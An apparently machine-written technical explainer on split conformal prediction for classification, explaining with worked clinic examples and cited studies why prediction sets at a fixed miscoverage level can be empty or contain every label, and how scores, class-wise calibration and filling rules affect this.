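# Why conformal prediction sets at a fixed miscoverage level can come out empty or uninformatively large in classification

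## How split conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of labels where an ordinary classifier returns one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true label. It works with any classifier, accurate or not. The user first fixes the miscoverage level α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label. The probability that the set contains the true label is called the coverage, and with α = 0.10 it is at least 90%.

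Users of split conformal prediction choose the coverage level, but they can't fix the number of labels returned. In *Backward Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) trained a classifier to tell benign from malignant breast masses and set the target coverage to 98%. In 200 runs with one test patient each, 33 returned both labels and one returned an empty set. A set with both labels is always correct but doesn't help a doctor, and an empty set is always wrong because the mass must be either benign or malignant. The procedure can produce both results even when it is working correctly.

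### The procedure

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the mathematical framework to the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer. Full conformal prediction retrains the classifier for every candidate label of every new input, which is rarely practical with a large model. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues had already described split conformal prediction in 2002, which needs less computation because it trains the classifier only once. Most people now use this version.

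1. Divide the labelled data in two and train the classifier on one part. The other part is the calibration set; call the number of examples in it n.
2. Choose a conformal score: a number that measures how badly a candidate label fits an input, with higher meaning worse. A common choice is one minus the classifier's probability for the label.
3. Run the classifier on the calibration set and write down the score of each example's true label.
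4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. This score is the threshold, q̂.
5. For a new input, score every possible label, and put into the set every label that scores at or below q̂.

The calibration examples must not be used in training. A classifier usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so scores from training examples would be too low, and a threshold computed from them would exclude too many true labels.

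Here is the whole thing with invented numbers. A clinic holds back 19 patients whose diagnoses it knows, and the scores of their true labels, once sorted, are

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.43, 0.52, 0.64, 0.81.

With α = 0.10, the rank is 20 × 0.90 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.64. A diagnosis therefore enters the set if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.36. For a new patient, Ann, the classifier gives a 94% probability to benign and 6% to malignant. The scores are 0.06 and 0.94, so her set is {benign}. For another new patient, Bea, it gives 55% to benign and 45% to malignant. Her scores are 0.45 and 0.55, both below 0.64, so her set contains both diagnoses.

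Suppose the clinic had chosen 80% coverage instead. The rank drops to 16 and the threshold to 0.43. Ann's set is still {benign}. Bea's scores of 0.45 and 0.55 are now both above the threshold, so her set is empty, although the classifier and the 19 calibration patients are the same as when her set contained both labels.

With two classes, a prediction set can be empty, contain either label alone, or contain both. A set with exactly one label is called a singleton, and a set with every possible label is called the full set. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat only singletons as real predictions, because the full set always contains the true label and the empty set never does.

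### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The guarantee requires only that the calibration examples and the new example be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are too, even though each draw affects the next, so exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one population.

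Exchangeability can still fail when a dataset contains many images of the same person. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) used synthetic passport-style photographs of 275 identities, 247 of which appeared under more than one type of fault. Splitting the data by type of fault would have put the same faces in both the calibration and test sets and made coverage look better than it was, so they split by identity. The median identity still had 14 or 15 similar images, so they had to assume that images were exchangeable.

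Under this assumption, the proof is short. Let k be the rank (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, and suppose first that no two scores are equal.

- The new input has a true label, and that label has a score, even though nobody can compute it yet. The set contains the true label exactly when this score is at or below q̂, the k-th smallest calibration score.
- That happens exactly when the new score ranks k-th or lower among all n+1 scores, the calibration scores and its own together.
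- The classifier saw none of the n+1 examples in training and scores all of them by the same rule, so the scores are exchangeable too. The new score is then equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks.
- The probability that its rank is at most k is therefore k/(n+1), and because k is at least (n+1)(1−α), this is at least 1−α.

The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is, how the data are distributed, or how large n is. It also explains the n+1 in the rank. With 20 calibration scores and α = 0.10, the new score can fall into any of 21 positions, so the conformal rule takes the 19th score (21 × 0.90 = 18.9, rounded up) and gets coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking the 18th score, on the grounds that 18 is 90% of 20, would give coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%.

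Rounding up adds less than one to the rank, so the same proof yields a ceiling as well as a floor:

1−α ≤ coverage ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

For the clinic's 19 patients, coverage is 18/20, exactly 90%. With 500 calibration examples it is 451/501, or 90.02%. Ties between scores leave the lower bound on coverage unchanged but raise the upper bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the increase by the probability that the new score equals one of the others. Ties can occur with, for example, a small decision tree that produces only a few distinct probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, do not worry about ties in practice, because adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores removes them.

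So coverage is close to exact as well as guaranteed. The upper bound on coverage matters as much here as the lower bound. It leaves hardly any safety margin to trim, so two-label sets are not the result of excess caution. It also means that, however accurate the classifier, its sets must miss the true label in close to a fraction α of cases.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% is an average over two things at once: the new inputs, and the calibration sets that chance might have supplied.

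A clinic has only one calibration set, and once it has fixed its threshold, the coverage over all future patients is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates present Vovk's result that this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With 19 examples the spread is much wider, and by the same formula about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%.

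Coverage averaged over inputs can hide large differences between groups. Suppose nine in ten patients belong to a group whose sets always contain the true label, while the sets for everyone else never do. Average coverage is 90%, so the guarantee holds. Having 90% coverage for each patient would be much better, but Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) note in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that no method can guarantee this without strong assumptions about the data.

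The coverage guarantee does not limit set size. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with scores that are pure noise. In a two-class version, each diagnosis gets a random score between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the patient. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold settles near 0.90, and each diagnosis enters the set with probability 0.90, independently of the other. About 81% of patients then receive both labels, 18% receive one label chosen by chance, and 1% receive none. Half of the single labels are correct, so coverage is 81% + 9% = 90%, as guaranteed, even though the sets carry no information about any patient.

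### Which score, and how many thresholds

Whether the sets are useful therefore depends mostly on the score. The clinic's example used the probability score, which is one minus the classifier's probability for the label. This score is known as LAC, after *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016). Only the order of the scores affects the set, so any increasing function of the probability score gives the same sets. The breast cancer experiment used one such function, the negative logarithm of the probability.

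The probability score produces the smallest sets on average, at least when the classifier's probabilities are accurate. However, it applies the same probability cut-off to easy and hard inputs, and Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover the easy ones too often and the hard ones too rarely.

Romano and colleagues designed the cumulative score, known as APS (adaptive prediction sets), to even this out. It ranks the labels from most to least probable, then adds each label's probability to those of the labels ranked above it. If three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their cumulative scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0.

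The original cumulative score counts only a random fraction of the candidate label's own probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Romano and colleagues give a small example with these same three probabilities, assumed to be exactly correct, and a target coverage of 50%. The top label alone would cover 60% of cases. The random fraction causes it to be left out one time in six, which leaves the set empty and lowers coverage to five sixths of 60%, or 50%. Angelopoulos and Bates drop the randomness and always include the top label, so their version never returns an empty set. Two analysts who both report using the cumulative score may therefore get quite different numbers of empty sets.

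All classes can share one threshold, or each class can have its own. With a shared threshold, a class that is much more common than the other supplies most of the calibration scores and so largely determines q̂. Coverage in the rare class can then fall far below the target while average coverage stays close to it. In the face-photograph study, a shared threshold gave about 90% coverage overall, but for one of the 14 photo requirements, the sets contained the true label for only 37% of the photographs that violated it.

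Class-wise calibration, also called Mondrian or label-conditional calibration, deals with this by computing a separate threshold for each class from that class's calibration examples. Because the class of a new input is unknown, the procedure compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that label. "Malignant", for example, enters the set if its score is at or below the malignant threshold. The rank argument then applies within each class, so coverage is at least 1−α among both malignant and benign cases. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova switched to this method, average coverage of rule-breaking photographs rose to between 89% and 92% across the 14 requirements. However, each threshold rests on fewer examples. If a class has so few that the required rank exceeds their number (fewer than nine, at α = 0.10), its threshold is infinite and its label enters every set.

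### The same set from p-values

There is a second way to arrive at the same set, and it has the advantage of showing what happens at every α at once. The conformal p-value of a candidate label is the share of scores at least as bad as the label's own, counting the candidate itself:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the candidate's score) / (n+1).

A small p-value means that the new example, if given that label, would look unusual next to the calibration examples, which is evidence against the hypothesis that it is exchangeable with them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the conformal set contains exactly the labels whose p-value is greater than α.

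For Ann, 14 of the clinic's 19 calibration scores are at or above 0.06 and none reaches 0.94, so her p-values are 15/20 = 0.75 for benign and 1/20 = 0.05 for malignant. Bea's are 0.20 for benign and 0.15 for malignant. Ann gets a single label at any α of at least 0.05 and below 0.75. Bea gets a single label only if α is at least 0.15 and below 0.20. She gets both labels at a smaller α and neither at a larger one.

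## Theory: why one level gives some inputs no label and others both

### Each input has its own range of levels

Ann's and Bea's p-values follow a pattern that holds for every input with two possible labels. Call the larger p-value a and the smaller one b. Because a label needs a p-value above α, the input gets

- both labels if α is below b;
- one label if α is at least b and below a;
- no label if α is a or higher.

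This input gets a single label only at levels from b up to a, and this range is much wider for Ann than for Bea. The clinic has to choose one α for all its patients, and the same α can give one patient both labels and another patient none.

Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, summarise each input by its confidence, 1−b, and its credibility, a, where a and b are the largest and second-largest p-values, however many classes there are. Confidence is high when every label except the best one fits badly, and credibility is low when even the best label fits badly. Ann's prediction has 95% confidence and 75% credibility, and Bea's has 85% and 20%.

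High confidence alone is not enough to trust a prediction. In one of Gammerman and Vovk's examples, their classifier misread a handwritten 6 as a 4. The p-value was 1.43% for 4, 1.07% for 2, and below 1% for the other eight digits, including the right one. The confidence is therefore 98.93%, but the credibility is only 1.43%. The prediction set is empty at α = 0.05 and {2, 4} at α = 0.01. It contains a single label only when α is between 1.07% and 1.43%, and that label is wrong. Gammerman and Vovk would trust a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not below about 5%.

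Gammerman and Vovk also give the example of a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. At α = 0.10 the set contains only dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis. At 0.05 it also contains cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), and at 0.01 it contains five diagnoses. They call it a mistake to look at a single level, because a small change in α can turn an empty set or a list into one label. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) adds that inputs with quite different p-values can have the same set at the chosen level. Several levels can be used to describe an input, but the coverage guarantee applies to a level fixed in advance.

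The range also depends on the score. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) used the sepal lengths of 24 irises of two species, setosa and versicolor, to predict the species of a 25th, whose 6.8 cm sepal was the longest in the sample. Their first score, the distance to the nearest flower of the candidate species divided by the distance to the nearest flower of the other species, gave p-values of 0.08 for setosa and 0.32 for versicolor. Their second score, the distance from the average of the candidate species, gave 0.04 and 0.08. At α = 0.08, the first score therefore returns only versicolor, which is correct, and the second returns an empty set.

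Each input has its own range of α that gives it a single label, and the definition of a p-value doesn't require these ranges to overlap. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested a score that measures the distance to the nearest example of the candidate class, with class-wise calibration, on a two-class dataset of chemicals. They started from 100 labelled examples, predicted 200 more, and repeated this 100 times. Even at the α they found that gave the most single labels, only about 40% of the chemicals got one, and the rest got an empty set or both labels.

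### The probability score switches at the classifier's error rate

When there are two classes, their probabilities add up to 1, so their probability scores do too. Unless the scores are equal, one is below 1/2 and the other is above it. The true label scores above 1/2 exactly when the classifier makes an error by giving the other label the higher probability. The number of calibration scores above 1/2 is therefore the number of errors, E, that the classifier made on the calibration set.

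If the threshold q̂ is below 1/2, no input can get both labels, because one of its two scores is always at least 1/2. An input whose scores are both above q̂ gets no label. If q̂ is above 1/2, every input gets at least one label, and an input close to 50/50 gets both.

The other n−E calibration scores are below 1/2. So q̂ is below 1/2 when its rank, (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, is at most n−E, which works out to

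α ≥ (E+1)/(n+1).

The right-hand side is roughly the classifier's error rate. When α is above it, empty sets are possible and two-label sets are not. When α is below it, the opposite is true.

Take 99 calibration patients and α = 0.10, so that the threshold is the 90th score.

- With 4 errors, 95 scores are below 1/2 and the 90th is one of them. Suppose it is 0.38. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.62, and a patient at 60/40 gets no label.
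- With 15 errors, only 84 scores are below 1/2, so the 90th is the sixth lowest of the 15 error scores. Suppose it is 0.70. A label now needs a probability of only 0.30, and the patient at 60/40 gets both.

The switch comes between nine errors and ten.

This happens because coverage has to be close to 90% in both cases. A classifier with 4 errors in 99 would cover about 96% of patients if every set contained only the most probable label. The conformal rule lowers coverage by about six percentage points by removing the labels with the lowest probabilities. If those labels are right 60% of the time, about 10% of patients get an empty set. For the classifier with 15 errors, the most probable labels cover only about 85% of patients. The rule gains five points by adding second labels where they are most probable, and if these are right 40% of the time, about 12.5% of patients get both labels.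 Improving a classifier while keeping α the same can therefore turn two-label sets into single labels and later into empty sets.

The digits from Gammerman and Vovk's example show a similar change as data accumulate. Shafer and Vovk predicted 9,298 of them in random order at α = 0.05, each from all the earlier ones with a nearest-neighbour score. Among the first 7,291 prediction sets, 126 had more than one label and 205 were empty. Among the last 2,007, none had more than one label and 81 were empty. The derivation above does not strictly apply to ten classes and a distance-based score, but the nearest-neighbour classifier had by then become accurate enough that every set without exactly one label was empty. Gammerman and Vovk give its error rate on these digits as 2.2%, less than half of α.

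With two classes and the probability score, every input's larger p-value is at least (E+1)/(n+1) and its smaller p-value is at most this value, so the ranges of all inputs meet at the switch. At or just below this level, nearly every input gets one label, which is the classifier's own prediction. The user then has a guarantee on the classifier's accuracy but hardly any information about which inputs are doubtful.

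A few inputs may not get exactly one label at any α. The first clinic had 3 errors among its 19 patients, so its switch is at 4/20 = 0.20. A patient at 51/49 has scores of 0.49 and 0.51, and none of the 19 calibration scores lies between them, so both p-values are 0.20. This patient gets both labels at any α below 0.20 and neither at 0.20 or above. More calibration data would close most such gaps.

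### One population at three levels

Suppose that a classifier gives the two labels probabilities of 1 and 0 on 70% of inputs, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the other 30%. Suppose also that these probabilities are exactly right and that calibration data are plentiful. The classifier is then wrong on 40% of the uncertain inputs, or 12% of all inputs. The true label scores 0 on 70% of inputs, 0.4 on 18% and 0.6 on 12%.

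- At α = 0.05, the threshold is the score that 95% of true labels do not exceed, which is 0.6. The uncertain inputs get both labels.
- At α = 0.15, the threshold is 0.4, and they get only the more probable label.
- At α = 0.35, the threshold is 0, and they get none.

The certain inputs get one label every time, but the uncertain ones go from two labels to none, even though neither those inputs nor the classifier has changed.

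Because so many scores are tied, coverage in this example is 100%, 88% and 70%, higher than the targets of 95%, 85% and 65%. Breaking the ties with a little random noise would bring coverage down to the targets. At α = 0.15, one in six of the uncertain inputs would then get an empty set.

With the probability score, then, empty sets and two-label sets occur for the same kind of input. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call an empty set "novelty rejection", which suggests an input unlike the training data, and a two-label set "ambiguity rejection". The term "novelty" suits the long-sepalled iris, which was far from both species, but not an input with 60/40 label probabilities, which may be ordinary but hard to classify. How well empty sets identify novel inputs in practice is a question for the applied studies.

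### One two-class rule cannot give both kinds of set

In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman prove that with two classes, a fixed rule of this type cannot give some inputs an empty set and others both labels, even if each class has its own threshold.

Suppose the prediction set includes the first label when its probability is at least t₁, and the second when its probability is at least t₂. The two probabilities add up to 1. If some input gets no label, its probabilities are below t₁ and t₂, so t₁ + t₂ is greater than 1. If some input gets both labels, its probabilities are at least t₁ and t₂, so t₁ + t₂ is at most 1. The same thresholds therefore can't give some inputs no label and others both.

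For example, suppose a prediction set includes "benign" when its probability is at least 0.7 and "malignant" when its probability is at least 0.2. The cut-offs add up to 0.9. Patients whose probability of benign is between 0.7 and 0.8 get both labels, and everyone else gets one. If the cut-off for malignant rises to 0.4, the sum is 1.1. Patients whose probability of benign is between 0.6 and 0.7 now get no label, and nobody gets both.

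With class-wise calibration, empty sets are possible only if one cut-off on the probability of benign, not necessarily 1/2, keeps the error rate at or below α within each class, benign and malignant. If no such cut-off exists, some patients get both labels.

The proof applies to one set of thresholds at a time, so the one run in the breast cancer experiment that returned an empty set must have had a different threshold from the 33 runs that returned both labels. When α is close to the classifier's error rate, chance differences between calibration sets can move the threshold across 1/2.

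The proof also works only for two classes. With three classes and a cut-off of 0.4, an input with probabilities 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 gets no label, while one with 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07 gets two. With K classes and a shared cut-off t, an empty set is possible only if t is greater than 1/K, and a set with two or more labels is possible only if t is at most 1/2. No cut-off meets both conditions when there are two classes, but with ten classes, any cut-off above 0.1 and up to 0.5 does.

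Finally, one label's score must fall as the other's rises, as happens when the scores are probabilities that sum to one. The random scores in the pure-noise example were not related this way, so one threshold gave some patients both labels and others none. Distances can also both be small or both be large. Suppose the average sepal is 5 cm long in setosa and 6 cm in versicolor, and the set includes each species whose average is within 0.7 cm of the flower's sepal length. A flower with a 5.5 cm sepal gets both labels, and one with a 6.8 cm sepal gets neither.

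Shafer and Vovk tested three scores at α = 0.08 by drawing 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers, predicting the species of one flower in each, and counting the results. The third score came from a simplified support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two species with a band.

| Score | Both labels | One label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 795 | 196 | 9 |
| Distance from species average | 477 | 474 | 49 |
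| Support vector machine | 762 | 237 | 1 |

Since each sample produced its own p-values, these totals do not prove that a single rule gives both kinds of set, but they do show how much the score matters. Measuring the distance from the species average more than doubled the number of single labels compared with nearest neighbours, and produced five times as many empty sets. Shafer and Vovk attribute this partly to ties. The other two scores often take equal values, which raised their coverage to about 96%, whereas the species-average score had the intended 92%.

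### Why the smallest sets include empty ones

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman did not set out to produce empty sets. They looked for the rule with the smallest average number of labels among all rules with coverage of at least 1−α. Their theorem is that, if the true probabilities are known, the best rule includes every label whose probability is at least some fixed cut-off. The cut-off is the value below which the true label's probability falls in a share α of cases. (They assume that no large group of cases sits exactly at the cut-off. Otherwise the rule may have to include some borderline labels at random.)

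The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests. Adding a label to an input's set increases its size by one and its coverage by the label's probability. A label with probability 0.95 therefore adds more coverage than one with probability 0.6, even if they belong to different inputs. Adding the most probable labels first, across all inputs, and stopping when overall coverage reaches 1−α gives the smallest average set size that meets the target. If an input's most probable label has not been added by then, its set is empty.

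In the 70/30 population, a user who wants only 70% coverage can get it by labelling only the certain inputs, which gives an average of 0.7 labels per input. Giving each input its best label would cover 88% but use an average of one label per input. Judged by average set size, an empty set is better than a correct single label because it contains fewer labels.

Sadinle and colleagues illustrate the class-wise version of the theorem with three equally common classes, each normally distributed in the plane. They call the area where the prediction set is empty the null region.

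- At α = 0.2 in each class, the areas for the three labels do not overlap at all, and a null region lies between them.
- At α = 0.1, the null region is smaller, and a region with more than one label has appeared.
- At α = 0.05, the null region has gone, and the region with several labels has grown.

The middle case shows that three classes can produce both kinds of set at once. At α = 0.2, the null region includes inputs where all three classes have a probability of about 1/3, or two have about 1/2 each. These inputs get no label, even though a list of plausible labels would be most useful for them.

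*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels, Sadinle et al. (2019)*, a page of code from MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, repeats the example with one shared threshold. It also explains that sets are empty at the border between two labels because the model is uncertain there. The code calibrates on its training points, so its pictures illustrate the effect, but the coverage guarantee does not apply to them.

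How small α must be to remove the null region depends on how well the classes separate. When Sadinle and colleagues classified three species of iris, a null region remained even at 98% coverage in each class. There was none at 90% coverage when they sorted abalones into three heavily overlapping age groups. The abalone cut-off was 0.217, below the 1/3 at which empty sets become possible, and the sets contained 1.78 labels on average.

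One could measure set size differently. In *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) compare ten measures, one of which counts only the labels in excess of one. An empty set then scores the same as a set with one label, so a method gains nothing directly by leaving a set empty. The measure still allows empty sets, and when two methods have the same number of excess labels, Vovk and colleagues prefer the one with more empty sets.

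### The cumulative score leaves confident inputs empty

The randomised cumulative score produces empty sets for different inputs. In a two-class problem, let p be the probability of the top label and u the random fraction between 0 and 1. The top label scores u × p, and the other label scores p + u × (1−p).

The prediction set excludes the top label when u × p is above the threshold q̂. This can't happen if p is at or below q̂. If p is above q̂, it happens with probability 1 − q̂/p, which increases with p. The set includes the second label with probability (q̂ − p)/(1 − p) if p is below q̂, and never includes it otherwise.

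If the probabilities are accurate, the true label's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so q̂ approaches 1−α as the calibration set grows. At α = 0.10, an input with label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels 75% of the time and always gets at least one. An input with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 never gets both and gets no label about 5% of the time. If one label has probability 1, the input gets no label 10% of the time. Coverage is exactly 90% in all three cases, as the score is designed to achieve.

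One fixed threshold therefore produces two-label sets for doubtful inputs and empty sets for confident ones. This does not contradict the proof above, because the rule is no longer a cut-off on probability. The 70/30 population shows the contrast:

| α | Probability score: certain inputs | Probability score: uncertain inputs | Cumulative score: certain inputs | Cumulative score: uncertain inputs |
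|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | one label | both labels | 5% get none, the rest one | 87.5% get both, the rest one |
| 0.15 | one label | one label | 15% get none, the rest one | 62.5% get both, the rest one |
| 0.35 | one label | no label | 35% get none, the rest one | 12.5% get both, the rest one |

In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) point out that in the extreme case of a perfect classifier, the procedure would return the correct label with probability 1−α and an empty set with probability α. The empty sets would fall on random inputs, even though the classifier had identified the correct label for each. They conclude that equal coverage for every input is a poor goal when a very accurate classifier is possible. In their experiments with photographs in 1,000 classes, the cumulative score instead produced large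 sets because the many tiny probabilities were noisy.

The same paper defends the randomness as a way to hit the target coverage exactly. If a set of k labels would have 91% coverage and a set of k−1 labels 89%, choosing between them with equal probability gives 90%. The paper argues that the randomness matters little in practice because the random and non-random sets differ by at most one label. That is reasonable with 1,000 classes, but with two classes, a difference of one label determines whether the set gives an answer.

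### Versions that always keep the top label

Several variants remove the randomness or the empty sets, and with two classes they give very different results.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a non-random version that counts the candidate label's full probability. It adds labels in ranked order up to and including the one that takes the sum past the threshold, so the set always contains the top label. *Conformal Prediction* (2024), a benchmark study of predictions on graphs, notes that popular introductions to the subject use a non-random version because it is simpler to explain.

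With two classes, this simplicity often puts both labels in the set. The second label's cumulative score is always 1 because it is the sum of both probabilities. In the clinic with 19 calibration patients, the classifier was wrong three times, so three of the calibration scores are exactly 1. At α = 0.10, the 18th score is one of these, so the threshold is 1 and every patient gets both labels, including Ann, whose probabilities are 94% and 6%. At α = 0.20, the threshold falls to 0.99, but any patient whose top probability is 0.99 or less still gets both.

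Fixing the random fraction at 0 instead of 1 avoids this. A label's score is then the summed probability of the labels ranked above it, so the top label scores 0 and is always in the set. For the clinic at α = 0.10, the threshold is 0.64, Ann gets {benign}, and Bea gets both labels, as with the probability score. At α = 0.20, the threshold is 0 and everyone gets one label. With two classes, this version gives the same sets as using the probability score and adding the top label to any empty set.

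A third variant keeps the random score and adds the top label only to sets that would otherwise be empty. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) applies this rule to a two-class dataset of molecules. The rule filled the 2.6% of sets that were empty and raised coverage from 90.6% to 93.0%.

*Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the cumulative score as avoiding the empty sets that the probability score produces, but giving much larger sets. This is true of the versions that always keep the top label, but the original randomized version also produces empty sets.

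### Filling the empty sets, and what it hides

The simplest way to fix empty sets, whichever score is used, is to add the label the classifier ranks highest. Adding a label cannot lower coverage, so the guarantee still holds. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), on detecting objects in images, uses this fix instead of more careful ones because its only goal is to control errors.

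Sadinle and colleagues also show that, once the empty sets are filled, the average number of labels exceeds the smallest possible average without empty sets by at most the share of inputs whose sets were empty. With two classes, it equals that smallest average. If any sets were empty, none had two labels, so after filling every set has exactly one label, the minimum when no set is empty.

In a two-class problem with the probability score and α above the error rate, filling the empty sets therefore gives back the original classifier. The clinic with 4 errors in 99 asked for 90% coverage and got empty sets for its doubtful patients. After filling, it has about 96% coverage and one label for every patient, but the sets no longer distinguish a patient with predicted probabilities of 60/40 from one at 99/1.

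That is Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman's main complaint about filling, although they propose it themselves as the quick solution. An empty region shows that the classes are well separated for the coverage the user asked for, so the user could have chosen a stricter level. Filling hides this and gives single labels to inputs that may be ambiguous. Requiring the sets to have optimal size doesn't prevent the problem. In the three-class example at α = 0.2, the three areas already have the required coverage and don't overlap, so giving the *whole* null region to one arbitrary class would also be optimal, with one label per input.

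For more than two classes they prefer a method they call accretive completion, which lowers the cut-offs until no set can be empty. An input with an empty set has every probability below its cut-off, so the cut-offs must add up to more than 1. It is therefore enough to bring their sum down to 1. The procedure works in small steps:

1. For each class, work out how much the average set size would grow if that class's cut-off were slightly lower.
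2. Lower the cut-off for which the growth is smallest.
3. Repeat until the cut-offs add up to 1 or less.

No cut-off rises, so coverage within each class cannot fall. For the three iris species at 98% coverage, the cut-offs fell from 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660 to 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411. Every flower then had one label, except one on the boundary between two species, which had both. There were too few irises to hold any back, so this result describes the flowers used to fit the model.

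Their larger test used handwritten digits, with a target of 95% coverage for each digit. Some of the 2,007 test images had empty sets at first. After completion, many of these images had several labels, and many of those were ambiguous even to the human eye. Filling would have given each initially empty set a single digit. The drawback of completion was that the sets averaged 1.27 labels per image and coverage was 98%, above the 95% target.

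With a shared cut-off, accretive completion lowers the cut-off to 1/K. For ten classes, that would let in every label with a probability of 10% or more, so Sadinle and colleagues recommend separate cut-offs when there are many classes. For two classes, the cut-off becomes 1/2, which is the same as filling empty sets with the top label, so it can't flag a doubtful patient. To flag the patients closest to 50/50 by giving them both labels, the clinic would have to choose an α below its classifier's error rate.

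Vovk and colleagues see no need to repair empty sets, which they call "superefficient". They treat low credibility as a warning that an input is unusual, and they prefer more warnings to fewer because the probability of one is guaranteed to be small. Earlier, however, Shafer and Vovk had written that empty and two-label sets are "equally uninformative" in practice.

The argument for keeping empty sets is strongest when the score measures how unusual an input is, as a distance-based score does. With the probability score and two classes, the inputs with the lowest credibility are those whose predicted probabilities are closest to 50/50. With the randomised cumulative score, an input gets an empty set only if the classifier was sure about it and the random draw was unlucky.

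## Theory: what coverage leaves open about single-label answers

### How often a single label is wrong

A doctor who gets a set with one diagnosis needs to know how often such sets are wrong. With two classes, this rate depends on α and on how many sets are empty or have both labels. An empty set always misses the true label and a two-label set never does, so every other miss is a singleton with the wrong label:

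α = P(empty) + P(singleton and wrong).

Rearranging gives the singleton error rate, the share of singletons that are wrong:

singleton error rate = (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton).

This treats miscoverage as exactly α. Averaged over calibration sets and without ties, it is within 1/(n+1) of that.

At α = 0.10, about 100 of 1,000 new inputs will have sets that miss the true label. The singleton error rate can still vary widely:

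| Two-label sets | Empty sets | Singletons | Wrong singletons | Singleton error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 600 | 100 | 16.7% |
| 0 | 60 | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | no singletons |

The last row meets the guarantee but is useless. Anyone could produce it without a classifier by returning both labels 90% of the time and no label otherwise.

Singletons are wrong more often than α exactly when empty sets make up less than a fraction α of non-singleton sets. With the probability score, this happens when α is below the classifier's error rate, because some sets then contain two labels and none are empty. When α is above the error rate, singletons are wrong less often than α.

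Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, warn that users will be tempted to look only at singletons, and that these are usually wrong more often than α because two-class problems often produce few empty sets. They tested decision trees and random forests on ten two-class datasets and reported the miscoverage and the average number of labels per set, from which the singleton error rate can be calculated. On the german dataset, which has 1,000 examples, the decision tree's sets had 1.623 labels on average at α = 0.10. The probability score cannot produce both empty and two-label sets here, so about 62% of sets had two labels and 38% had one. Two-label sets always contain the true label, so the 10.3% miscoverage came entirely from singletons, about 27% of which were wrong.

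| α | Decision tree: singletons | Of these, wrong | Random forest: singletons | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 38% | 27% | 44% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 23% | 9% | 12% |

The decision tree was wrong on 37% of all inputs. At 99% coverage, only 4% of inputs received a single label, and nearly a quarter of those labels were still wrong. Lowering α makes single-label answers more accurate only if the classifier's most confident predictions are more accurate than its others, which was truer of the random forest than of the tree.

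The chess dataset kr-vs-kp shows the opposite case. The tree misclassified only 2.6% of inputs, and its sets at α = 0.10 averaged 0.902 labels. About 9.8% of the sets were therefore empty, and these account for nearly all of the 10.1% miscoverage. Only about 0.3% of the singletons were wrong.

### Estimating the error rate without knowing the labels

A user can count empty sets and singletons without knowing any true labels. After m predictions with e empty sets and s singletons, the estimated singleton error rate is (mα − e)/s.

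Linusson and colleagues used this formula in 2016. In 2018 they used a different method, which Johansson and colleagues extended. The method ranks the new inputs by confidence, which is one minus the smaller p-value, and rejects those with the lowest confidence. If α is one minus the lowest confidence accepted, the estimated error rate is mα divided by the number of inputs accepted.

This version does not subtract empty sets. That hardly matters with two classes and the probability score, because an α chosen this way is never above the level at which empty sets begin. With other scores, some accepted inputs could have empty sets, which would make the estimate too high.

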